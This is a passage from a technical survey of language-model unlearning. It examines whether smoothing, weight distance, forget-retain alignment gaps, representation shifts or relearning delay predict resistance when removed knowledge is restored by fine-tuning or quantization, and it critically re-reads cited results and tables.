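The other four variants smooth the loss in different ways. Randomized smoothing averages the loss over random changes to the weights. A gradient penalty explicitly adds the term $\rho\lVert\nabla J_f\rVert$, and curvature regularization penalizes how much the gradient changes over a short step. Weight averaging combines checkpoints from the unlearning run.

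### Recovery with and without smoothing

To test relearning, Fan and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a few forget examples and averaged the results over five random draws. The table shows their scores converted to accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing gives 25%. Relearning lasted one epoch except in the last column.

| Method | MMLU | Before relearning | 20 examples | 40 examples | 60 examples | 20 examples, 3 epochs |
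|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44% | 26% | 43% | 61% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO, SAM | 42% | 26% | 30% | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| NPO, randomized smoothing | 41% | 26% | 35% | 50% | 59% | 58% |
| NPO, curvature regularization | 43% | 25% | 38% | 56% | 57% | 48% |
| NPO, gradient penalty | 45% | 27% | 39% | 56% | 57% | 57% |
| NPO, weight averaging | 46% | 26% | 31% | 55% | 60% | 57% |
| Gradient difference | 43% | 27% | 55% | 63% | 64% | 64% |
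| Gradient difference, SAM | 46% | 28% | 35% | 55% | 56% | 47% |
| RMU | 57% | 34% | 61% | 63% | 64% | 64% |
| RMU, SAM | 57% | 34% | 58% | 59% | 60% | 59% |

Smoothing slowed recovery for every method but did not prevent it. After 60 examples, accuracy had risen by 37 percentage points for plain NPO and by 29 for NPO with SAM. The advantage from smoothing was much larger when the model saw the same 20 examples three times.

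This test trains on forget data and has no retrained model for comparison, so part of the rise could come from new learning. Fan and colleagues also relearned with 60 examples from unrelated datasets of news, mathematics problems and film reviews. NPO with SAM again kept more of its forgetting than plain NPO, which is better evidence that smoothing helps prevent old knowledge from returning.

SAM helped less on MUSE. NPO cut verbatim recall of the *Harry Potter* books from 99.6 to zero, and relearning brought it back to 67.5 without SAM and 58.4 with it. On news articles, recall was 58.3 before unlearning, and relearning brought it back to 56.6 without SAM and 51.5 with it.

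### The relearn margin

Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, describe what smoothing should achieve in terms of distance. Their relearn margin is the smallest change to the unlearned model's weights that restores the removed behavior. If the forget region $F$ is the set of models with that behavior, the margin is

$$m(\theta_u)=\min_{\theta\in F}\lVert\theta-\theta_u\rVert.$$

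It can't exceed the distance to the original model, which lies in $F$, but it can be much smaller.

Flattening the loss should widen the margin $m$. If restoring the behavior requires the unlearning loss to change by $\Delta$, and its gradient norm never exceeds $G$ along the way, then $m\ge\Delta/G$. For example, a required change of 2 and a maximum gradient norm of 20 give a margin of at least 0.1. This bound guarantees a wide margin only if the gradient stays small over the whole distance, but SAM directly controls the loss only within a neighborhood of radius $\rho$.

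Even a known relearn margin is not enough to predict whether retain-only fine-tuning will bring the forgotten data back. Both edits to the two-weight model have a margin of exactly 1, because the forget input has length 1, yet retain training partly reverses one edit and leaves the other unchanged. The margin measures the shortest way back for an attacker who can choose any direction, while ordinary training follows the gradient of its own data.

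Yan and colleagues' method, PRISM, combines SAM with two other components. It trains the model against a probe, a small classifier that detects undesired content in the network's internal activations, and it removes the part of each forget gradient that lies along the retain gradient. They tested each component by leaving it out. The table gives scores on the *Harry Potter* books after 100 relearning steps:

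| Version | Verbatim recall, forget set | Knowledge, forget set | Knowledge, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 6.8 | 33.0 | 63.2 |
| Without smoothing of the weights | 16.7 | 32.3 | 60.5 |
| Without the probe | 11.1 | 41.0 | 62.5 |
| Without gradient projection | 15.7 | 29.1 | 58.4 |
| NPO with SAM | 15.6 | 35.4 | 60.7 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 34.1 | 61.3 |

Smoothing the weights reduced the return of verbatim text but had almost no effect on the return of knowledge. Removing the gradient projection raised verbatim recall nearly as much as removing the smoothing did, even with SAM still in place. Protecting the retain loss therefore seems to matter too, as the damage-and-repair account predicts.

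Yan and colleagues measured a margin in the model's activations, not the relearn margin itself. The median distance from the probe's decision boundary was 24.9% larger than in the original model. PRISM trains the model to move forget examples away from such a boundary, so this increase confirms that training worked but gives no information about distances in parameter space.

### Whether flatness causes the resistance

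The main evidence for flatness is that five different smoothing methods all slowed recovery. Fan and colleagues also varied the amount of smoothing. RMU updates only layers 5 to 7 of the model's 32, and perturbing those layers with SAM made the forget surface slightly flatter. Perturbing layers 1 to 7 made it flatter still and increased resistance to relearning.

But smoothing also changed the models' outputs. Fan and colleagues compared each unlearned model's output probabilities with the original's while adversarial prompts tried to extract the removed knowledge. Plain NPO barely changed the probabilities for the first few words of the answer, while the smoothed variants changed them clearly. This more thorough forgetting at the start of the answer could make a model harder to restore, even without a smoother loss surface.

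The results for different values of $\rho$ are also ambiguous. On the *Harry Potter* books, verbatim recall after relearning was 70.9 for $\rho=0.001$, 58.4 for 0.01 and 53.0 for 0.1, so more smoothing went with less recovery. But knowledge of the retain set had dropped from 35.5 at 0.01 to 23.9 at 0.1, and general damage to the model can also lower recall. Fan and colleagues write that a radius as large as 0.1 prevents effective forgetting, but their table shows zero recall before relearning at all three values.

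The size of the neighborhood raises another doubt. For NPO with SAM, Yan and colleagues used a radius of 0.01, within which SAM looks for the worst change to the weights. They used the AdamW optimizer with a learning rate of 0.00001. AdamW's first step changes nearly every weight by about the learning rate, so in a model with 7 billion weights it covers a distance of about $0.00001\times\sqrt{7{,}000{,}000{,}000}\approx0.84$. The first relearning step at that rate would move the model more than 80 times SAM's radius. If flatness explains resistance over 50 or 100 steps, the flat area must extend far beyond that radius.

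Changing the optimizer can help without explicit smoothing. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025) keeps the unlearning objective the same but gives the optimizer less information, either by rounding its updates coarsely or by estimating slopes from loss values instead of computing gradients. Both methods made unlearning more robust to later changes in the weights. Flatness may still play a part, since estimating slopes from randomly perturbed weights is mathematically close to minimizing a smoothed loss.

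More direct counterevidence comes from experiments on image classifiers in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2025). Adding SAM to gradient difference better preserved accuracy on retained and test images, but often left accuracy on the forget set higher than ordinary training did. Tang and Khanna therefore divided the network's weights into two groups according to their gradients on the forget set. Their method, Sharp MinMax, trains one group on the retain set with SAM and trains the other to make the forget loss sharper.

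On ImageNet's most strongly memorized images, the method scored 86.7 on a combined measure of forgetting and retained accuracy, compared with 78.8 for ordinary gradient difference. A model can raise its score by forgetting more than the retrained model does, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a closer match to retraining. In separate relearning tests, SAM reduced recovery, and Sharp MinMax was also robust. Tang and Khanna attribute Sharp MinMax's robustness to separating the weights used for the forget and retain sets, which confines the effect of relearning to the sharp part.

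Image classifiers can therefore resist relearning without a uniformly flat forget loss, though flatness may still be one of several ways to achieve resistance. A cleaner test would compare unlearned models with the same forget loss, retained accuracy and distance from the original model, but different sharpness along the directions that relearning takes.

### Low-loss volume around a model

A local learning coefficient summarizes the surroundings of a model without choosing a slice. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the model's own. Around a minimum, ignoring a logarithmic factor, this volume grows as

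$$V(\varepsilon)\propto\varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

and $\lambda$ is the coefficient. In a bowl that curves in $k$ directions and is flat in the rest, $\lambda=k/2$. The retain loss of the two-weight model depends on one weight, so its coefficient is 0.5. The combined loss on both examples depends on both weights and has a coefficient of 1. Halving $\varepsilon$ leaves 71% of the low-loss volume in the former case and 50% in the latter. A lower coefficient means more ways to change the weights at little cost.

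Large networks need an estimate. A sampler takes noisy gradient steps around the model $w^*$, with a pull that keeps it nearby, and compares the average loss it meets with the loss at $w^*$:

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\big(\mathbb E[\ell_n(w)]-\ell_n(w^*)\big).$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the average loss on $n$ examples, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampler is biased toward low loss. Because the sampler follows gradients, it can find directions that a random slice would miss.

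In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Muhamed and Smith estimated these coefficients for each layer, separately for forget and retain data. They used language models of 1, 8 and 28 million weights, with simple children's stories as the retain set and *Harry Potter* as the forget set. Gradient ascent lowered the coefficients in every layer by similar amounts, which they interpret as indiscriminate damage.

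RMU was more selective. It made the coefficients similar across layers on forget data but preserved the differences between layers on retain data. A jump in the coefficient also showed at which layer RMU had intervened. The methods differed more in larger models. The abstract of *The Geometry of Forgetting* reports that such patterns correlate with overall unlearning results, though only for these small models.

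The coefficients for forget data are harder to interpret than those for retain data. The volume rule assumes that the model is at a minimum of the loss, but unlearning moves it away from a minimum of the forget loss. If the sampler finds nearby models that fit the forget set better, $\mathbb E[\ell_n(w)]$ falls below $\ell_n(w^*)$ and the estimate becomes negative. A drop in the coefficient after gradient ascent could therefore mean that the forget loss has become flatter, or that a path of decreasing loss back to fitting the removed data starts near the model.

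## Whether distance from the original model predicts lasting removal

Flatness alone may not explain which models stay unlearned, and distance from the original model is a simpler possible explanation. Siddiqui and colleagues found that, for image classifiers, distance predicted resistance to relearning better than a loss barrier did. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested distance on language models in *Distance Is Not Enough* and found that it was a poor predictor. They argue that lasting removal depends on which weights unlearning changes rather than the total distance the weights move.

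### The forget-retain alignment gap

Chen and colleagues call a weight forget-critical if it matters more for forget data than for retain data, and retain-critical in the opposite case. To find such weights, they run 128 short passages from each set through the original model and record how strongly each input channel of a layer responds. Let $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ be the activation of channel $j$ on forget and retain data. For the weight $W_{ij}$, which connects channel $j$ to output $i$, the two kinds of importance are

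$$\mathcal F_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r+\epsilon},\qquad \mathcal R_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is one millionth and prevents division by zero. With $D$ the squared change that unlearning made to each weight, the forget-retain alignment gap is

$$\cos(\mathcal F,D)-\cos(\mathcal R,D).$$

A high score means that unlearning changed mostly forget-critical weights. A cosine ignores length, so doubling every change leaves the score the same.

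The score should predict recovery because the gradient for $W_{ij}$ contains the activation of channel $j$ as a factor. If retain data don't activate that channel, retain-only fine-tuning doesn't change its weights, so an edit to them survives. This argument holds only for small steps, and it weakens when later training includes forget data, which activate the channel again.

The two-weight model, with original weights $(1,0.5)$, retain input $(1,0)$ and forget input $(0.6,0.8)$, shows how distance and the alignment gap can disagree:

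| Edit | New weights | Distance | Alignment gap | Forget prediction after edit | Forget prediction after retain training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the forget input | (0.4, −0.3) | 1 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Second weight only | (1, −0.75) | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| First weight only | (−4, 0.5) | 5 | −1.00 | −2 | 1 |

The edit to the first weight moves the model furthest, but retain training undoes it completely. Editing the second weight moves the model only a quarter as far, and the removal lasts because the retain input never uses that weight.

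### Correlations with recovery

Chen and colleagues unlearned 1%, 5% or 10% of TOFU's invented authors from Llama models with about 1 billion and 3 billion weights. They then fine-tuned each model for one epoch on retain data, forget data or both. They measured recovery by extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model can complete correctly when given the beginning. A score of 0.4 means that the model must be given the first 60% of the answer to complete the rest.

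The table gives Chen and colleagues' rank correlations between each predictor and the rise in extraction strength after training on both sets. A good predictor has a correlation near −1, because higher scores should go with less recovery. Since they also built an unlearning method on the alignment gap, they repeated the calculation without that method.

| Predictor | 1B models | 3B models | Both sizes |
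|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, all methods | −0.56 | −0.17 | −0.36 |
| Distance, without their method | −0.36 | +0.13 | −0.10 |
| Alignment gap, all methods | −0.92 | −0.72 | −0.78 |
| Alignment gap, without their method | −0.85 | −0.71 | −0.74 |

The paper's appendix lists both predictors and the recovery for every model. Recomputing the correlations from these figures reproduces the published values for distance but not for the alignment gap. Excluding Chen and colleagues' own method, the recomputed alignment-gap correlations are −0.33 for the 1B models and −0.31 for the 3B models. Rounding in the listed scores is too small to explain the difference. A separate table gives the same −0.92 for an importance measure that appears to use forget activations alone, so the published correlations may come from another version of the score.

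Most of the remaining correlation comes from the difference between pruning, which sets selected weights to zero, and gradient-based methods, which change nearly all weights slightly. Among models unlearned with gradient difference, NPO or RMU, the correlation calculated from the listed scores is +0.33 at 1B and −0.13 at 3B. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the score ranks such methods only coarsely.

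The loss barrier on the straight line between the original 1B model and the unlearned model was zero for every usable model except those from an older pruning method, so it could not be used to rank the others in this experiment.

### Large distances without removal and small ones with it

Random noise is the clearest case in which the weights move far but the model forgets almost nothing. Chen and colleagues added noise to Qwen2.5-14B, which moved the weights a distance of 404 but lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions only from 58.3% to 56.2%. Accuracy did not rise during retain-only fine-tuning either, so a test that measured only recovery would have counted the noise as successful unlearning.

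On a scale where 100 is a cosine of 1, the alignment gap was 9.20 for Chen and colleagues' own method, 0.39 for random noise, and only 0.19 for RMU. Random noise therefore scored higher than RMU, even though RMU had removed something and lowered accuracy to 47.9%.

The 3B models on TOFU show that a small distance can be enough. The scores are averages over the three forget-set sizes, and utility combines nine measures of performance on other questions.

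| Method | Distance | Alignment gap | Extraction, unlearned | Extraction, after retain data | Extraction, after both sets | Utility, unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | – | – | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.082 | 0.658 |
| Gradient difference | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.195 | 0.380 | 0.553 | 0.584 |
| NPO | 1.5 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.108 | 0.281 | 0.663 |
| RMU | 1.5 | 0.007 | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.755 | 0.664 |
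| Selective Pruning | 191.9 | 0.941 | 0.187 | 0.299 | 0.443 | 0.589 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning | 182.2 | 3.538 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.147 | 0.499 |

Selective Pruning, the older method, moved the weights more than 100 times as far as NPO, yet its models recovered more of the forgotten answers after retain-only fine-tuning. NPO matched Chen and colleagues' own method, Forget-Retain Pruning, in resisting that fine-tuning, and it kept its utility. The alignment gap did not predict this result either, since NPO's was the lowest in the table. NPO showed its weakness only when later training included the forget set.

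### Pruning forget-critical weights

Forget-Retain Pruning ranks the weights that feed each output by forget importance, retain importance and size. In the main experiments it sets to zero the 3% of weights in the model's feed-forward layers that score highest on

$$\operatorname{rank}(\mathcal F_{ij})-\beta\operatorname{rank}(\mathcal R_{ij})+\lambda\operatorname{rank}(|W_{ij}|),$$

where $\beta$ sets the penalty for touching retain-critical weights and $\lambda$ favors large weights, whose removal has more effect.

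This method recovered least after training on both sets, but its utility was about a quarter lower than with retraining. The lost utility alone doesn't explain the resistance, because when Chen and colleagues matched 1B models at a utility of about 0.52, extraction strength still rose less after pruning (by 0.086 to 0.156) than after RMU (by 0.279 to 0.486).

They also compared the two pruning methods at a matched distance of about 120. Extraction strength rose by 0.049 for their method and 0.144 for Selective Pruning. This supports the claim that it matters which weights are pruned, although their model had also forgotten more to begin with and had lower utility.

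More training restored the answers. After ten epochs on both sets, extraction strength reached 0.752 for Forget-Retain Pruning, 0.820 for NPO and 0.999 for RMU. It rose to 0.365 for the retrained model, which was learning the answers for the first time. The pruned model therefore recovered far more than new learning would explain.

The gradient difference result on Qwen2.5-14B does not fit the account. The method cut cybersecurity accuracy to 24.5%, about chance, and retain-only fine-tuning raised it only to 27.5%, compared with 41.7% for Forget-Retain Pruning. Before fine-tuning, the gradient difference model scored 72.6% on MMLU, the general knowledge test, against 66.8% for the pruned model. It had moved the furthest from the original model, a distance of 507, and had an alignment gap of only 0.004. Chen and colleagues label it degenerate and leave it out of the ranking, but it did better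 than their pruned model on both tests.

### Moving the weights without changing the network

Distance is also ambiguous in principle, because different weights can compute the same function. Take a network with one input $x$ and two hidden units, each of which outputs zero when its own input is negative:

$$f(x)=v_1\max(0,w_1x)+v_2\max(0,w_2x).$$

With $w=(3,1)$ and $v=(1,2)$, the output at $x=1$ is 5. Swapping the units gives $w=(1,3)$ and $v=(2,1)$, which moves the weights by 3.2 but changes no output. Multiplying $w_1$ by 10 and dividing $v_1$ by 10 moves the weights by 27 and also changes no output. Setting $v_1$ to zero moves the weights by only 1 but lowers the output from 5 to 2.

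Swapping units doesn't affect later training either, but rescaling does. A small gradient step changes the output in proportion to the squared length of the output's gradient with respect to the weights. At $x=1$ this squared length is 15 for the original weights and about 905 for the rescaled ones, so the more distant copy would initially learn about 60 times as fast. The alignment gap has the same ambiguity, because it too compares weights position by position.

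*WARP* (Maheri, Cadet and colleagues, 2025) uses this freedom as a privacy defense. An attacker who has both the original and the unlearned model can subtract one from the other to get roughly the gradient of the forgotten example, and try to reconstruct the example from it. WARP therefore moves the weights further away while keeping the predictions nearly the same, and also shrinks the gradients on the forget set. This reduced attackers' advantage by up to 92% when they could see the weights and 64% when they could see only the outputs. Extra distance can therefore hide what an edit removed, whether or not it makes the removal more lasting.

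### Rounding as a test of small edits

Companies often store the weights of language models in fewer bits to save memory, a process called quantization. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, showed that this can bring removed knowledge back. With $N$ bits, a simple scheme rounds each weight in a group to the nearest multiple of a step $\Delta$:

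$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\operatorname{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}.$$

If the largest weight is 200, the step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. At 4 bits, every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes zero, so changing a weight from 2 to 12 has no effect after rounding. The same edit would survive at 8 bits.

The table shows verbatim recall of the *Harry Potter* books in Zhang and colleagues' experiment:

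| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, retain loss | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, retain predictions held near the original's | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, retain loss | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, retain predictions held near the original's | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Across the methods that protected retained knowledge, models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. This is unusually direct evidence that the information was still in the models, because simple rounding uses no data, so it can't teach a model anything, and it did not raise recall in the retrained model.

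Zhang and colleagues explain the recovery by the small size of the edits, which leaves most rounded weights the same as the original's. Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, state that rounding erases an edit to a weight exactly when the old and new values round to the same multiple of the step size $\Delta$. An edit smaller than half a step can therefore survive rounding. With a step of 25, for example, changing a weight from 10 to 15 moves its rounded value from 0 to 25.

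The share of unchanged weights can also exaggerate how much of an edit rounding erases. If weights are spread evenly between rounding boundaries, shifting each one by 1 when the rounding step is 25 changes only 4% of the rounded weights, but each of those changes by 25, so the average change is still 1. Rounding has turned a small change to every weight into a larger change to a few, and whether the model still forgets depends on how it responds to those larger changes.

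Larger edits seem to survive better. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and updated only the parts of the network with the largest forget gradients. For NPO with a retain loss, verbatim recall of the books was then zero both before and after 4-bit rounding. Knowledge of the retain set fell from 57.0 to 46.1.

Ranjan and colleagues concentrate the edit in layers where the forget gradient is large relative to the retain gradient, so the same total distance comes from larger changes to fewer weights. A distance of 1 spread evenly over a million weights changes each by 0.001, while over 10,000 weights it changes each by 0.01. They report that their method leaves less residual memorization than competing methods at both 8-bit and 4-bit precision.

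Other recent results are mixed. *QUAIL* (2026) reports recovery rates above 80% in some settings and reduces them by training the model's output scores to change by at least a set amount. Most of the forgetting produced by the method in *KUDA* (2026), which alters internal representations, survived rounding to 8 or 4 bits. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit rounding raised the score for knowledge of the removed news articles from 19.4 to 28.8 but lowered the score for the removed books from 30.9 to 25.5.

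Siddiqui and colleagues also rounded the weights of unlearned image classifiers, but this did not bring back the forgotten photographs. Fine-tuning on retain data had restored many of them, so withstanding rounding doesn't show that a model will withstand training. Rounding disturbs every weight without regard to the data, while training follows a gradient. Unlearning also ran for up to 100 epochs, so its changes to the weights may have been large compared with the rounding step.

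### Distance between representations

Measuring a network's activations instead of its weights avoids some of these ambiguities. Xu and colleagues ran the same texts through language models before unlearning, after it and after relearning. For each layer $i$, they found the two directions in which the original model's activations vary most, and located each model's average activation $p_i$ in that plane. Their mean PCA distance, named after principal component analysis, averages the shift over $L$ layers:

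$$\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lVert p_i^{\text{unlearned}}-p_i^{\text{original}}\rVert.$$

They also used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks arrange the same inputs relative to one another. In its common linear form, with one centered row of activations per input in $X$ and $Y$, it is

$$\operatorname{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

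Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 for identical arrangements and 0 for unrelated ones. Reordering the hidden units doesn't affect CKA, but it can change the mean PCA distance.

Xu and colleagues applied gradient ascent to Yi-6B for 100 successive removal requests, then fine-tuned it on the forget data:

| Learning rate | PCA distance after unlearning | PCA distance after relearning | Forget accuracy after relearning | Retain accuracy after relearning |
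|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 9.6 | 2.1 | 80.8% | 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 11.5 | 1.4 | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 133.2 | 104.6 | 2.1% | 1.8% |

They conclude that a large distance before relearning predicts poor recovery. CKA followed the same pattern, staying near 1 in the two models that could recover and low in the one that could not. But the model that failed to recover the forget set had also lost nearly all its accuracy on the retain set. The distance therefore distinguished a generally damaged model from two repairable ones, which is less useful than identifying a model that has lost only the forget set.

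Xu and colleagues also tracked each weight's Fisher information over $n$ examples,

$$F_j=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\partial\ell_i}{\partial\theta_j}\right)^2,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. Mild unlearning lowered these values temporarily, and relearning restored them. After aggressive unlearning they stayed low, again in models that had lost their general abilities. When Chen and colleagues used Fisher information to measure importance in the alignment gap, the reported correlation with recovery was +0.57, the wrong sign for a predictor of resistance.

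Xu and colleagues came closer to selective removal in one case by updating only the weights with the most influence on the forget set. Forget accuracy fell from 78.9% to 37.8% and retain accuracy from 65.5% to 55.9%. Fine-tuning on half of the retain set raised forget accuracy only to 46.9%. The mean PCA distance on forget data was 11.8, almost the same as for the gradient-ascent model that recovered fully. But that model had relearned from forget data, so the two outcomes are not directly comparable. Because this test used only a limited amount of retain data, stronger relearning might still reverse the removal.

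### Minor components of representations

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) study which parts of a representation change during unlearning and which later return to their earlier state. They split the activations of Llama-3.1-8B into principal components, ordered by how much each varies across the forget set. A few dominant components account for most of the variation and many minor ones for the rest.

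Let $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ be a representation in the original, unlearned and relearned models. For component $v_k$, Xiao and colleagues measure its share of the unlearning change and the fraction of that change that relearning reverses:

$$\text{change}_k=\frac{|\langle h_u-h_o,v_k\rangle|}{\sum_j|\langle h_u-h_o,v_j\rangle|},\qquad \text{recovery}_k=\frac{\langle h_u-h_r,v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u-h_o,v_k\rangle}.$$

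The recovery ratio is 1 if relearning fully returns the representation to its original state and negative if relearning pushes it further away.

Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Minor components changed less and recovered less. A linear approximation predicts this pattern. If component $k$ has variance $\sigma_k^2$ and relearning lasts $T$ steps, then for some constant $c$

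$$\text{recovery}_k\approx1-e^{-c\sigma_k^2T}.$$

If $cT=1$, a component with variance 3 recovers 95% of its change, while one with variance 0.03 recovers 3%. Fazel and colleagues' account of knowledge graphs has the same form, in that later training quickly undoes an edit in directions that the later training data use heavily.

Xiao and colleagues' method removes the average activation and the dominant components before computing the unlearning loss. They combined it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which makes the outputs of feed-forward layers unlike the originals. They also tried it alongside CIR, an existing technique for removing dominant components from the gradients. After unlearning WMDP cybersecurity facts, they retrained on 80% of those facts and tested on the other 20%, splitting them so that one group revealed little about the other. The original model scored 57.6%.

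| Method | Before relearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU, minor components | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| RMU, CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| RMU, CIR and minor components | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking, minor components | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR and minor components | 25.9% | 31.6% |

Targeting minor components alone lowered accuracy after relearning by only 0.7 and 3.8 percentage points, but it helped more when combined with CIR. One reason may be that a loss on minor components can still change weights that affect dominant ones, whereas CIR restricts the weight updates directly.

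### Relearning convergence delay

Another approach is to measure relearning itself. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* defines the delay as the total excess error while a model relearns the forget set. If $\theta(t)$ is the model after training on forget data for time $t$, starting from the unlearned model, and $\theta^*$ is the model it finally reaches,

$$\text{delay}=\int_0^\infty\big[E_f(\theta(t))-E_f(\theta^*)\big]\,dt,$$

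where $E_f$ is the error or loss on the forget set. In practice, Tran and Woo replace the integral with a sum over a fixed number of steps. A model that starts with a high error and improves slowly has a long delay.

For gradient descent on a convex loss, which has no separate valleys, they prove that

$$\text{delay}\le\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_d}\big[L_f(\theta_u)-L_f(\theta^*)\big].$$

Here $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_d$ are the largest and smallest curvatures of the forget loss at the unlearned model. The ratio is large when the loss is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, which slows gradient descent. This result motivates their unlearning method, which they report outperformed existing methods in image classification and image generation, on both the older measures and the new one.

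The theory does not carry over easily to neural networks. It assumes that training reaches the same optimum from any starting point and that the curvature ratio never increases along the way. Neural network losses are not convex, and an overparameterized network usually has directions in which the forget loss is flat. In that case, $\lambda_d$ is zero and the bound is infinite. Even when the bound is finite, it is only a maximum, so raising it does not guarantee slower relearning.

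The delay also measures relearning from forget data, which can differ from recovery during retain-only fine-tuning. In the two-weight model, for example, the edit along the forget input and the edit to the second weight have the same delay, but only the edit to the second weight fully survives retain training.

### Models that have lost the ability to learn

A model may also relearn slowly because it has trouble learning anything. The distilled networks in Kodama and colleagues' experiment had this problem and failed to relearn the removed clause even when later training included it. *Not All Change Is Damage* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether models that resist relearning can still learn new tasks.

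They start with an unlearned language model and fine-tune a copy on the forgotten answers, recording the change in weights $\Delta$. They then add this change to the model and train a small set of extra weights $\phi$ to keep the answers suppressed:

$$\min_\phi\;J_f(\theta_\phi+\Delta)+\lambda\,\mathbb E_r\big[\operatorname{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p_\phi)\big].$$

The unlearning loss $J_f$ is low when the model has forgotten. The other term measures how much the model's predictions $p_\phi$ on retain data differ from those of a reference model $q$.

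If the reference $q$ comes from the unlearned model before the change $\Delta$, the defense penalizes every effect of fine-tuning on the retain data, including useful ones. Li and colleagues instead apply the same $\Delta$ to the reference so that the shared effects cancel, a method they call update-matched unlearning.

They tested both versions on Llama-3.2-3B after gradient difference had removed 40 TOFU questions. The scores for forgotten answers measure word overlap with the correct answer. The new task is classifying news articles, on which the model scored 86.7% before unlearning.

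| Defense | $\lambda$ | Forgotten answers, after training on 10% of forget set | Forgotten answers, after training on unrelated instructions | New-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.4 | 21.0 | 82.0% |
| Old reference | 1 | 23.9 | 18.6 | 78.9% |
| Updated reference | 1 | 25.0 | 19.1 | 85.2% |
| Old reference | 3 | 9.7 | 12.6 | 74.4% |
| Updated reference | 3 | 11.3 | 13.7 | 84.6% |

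The old reference with $\lambda=3$ gave the best defense against recovery, but that model was also the worst at learning the new task. The updated reference gave nearly the same protection and ten percentage points more accuracy. The higher accuracy at $\lambda=1$ also held on Qwen3-4B and on a benchmark of facts about real people. Li and colleagues used short trials of news classification to choose which version of each model to keep. This may favor that task, but accuracy also improved on three tasks not used in the selection.

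The same pattern appeared within a single training run. While the models learned to classify news, the score for forgotten answers rose by 2.9 points without a defense, by 0.9 with the updated reference and by 0.3 with the old one. The model with the old reference also learned the least about classifying news.

A relearning test can also be too weak to reveal anything. When Chen and colleagues trained with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW, none of their models recovered the forgotten answers, and a retrained model didn't learn them either.

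News classification is an imperfect control for TOFU because it requires a different skill from recalling facts about authors. A closer control would be to teach each unlearned model about new invented authors, using the same number of examples and training steps as in the relearning test. If the model learned the new authors as quickly as a retrained model did, its failure to recover the old ones would be much better evidence of removal.
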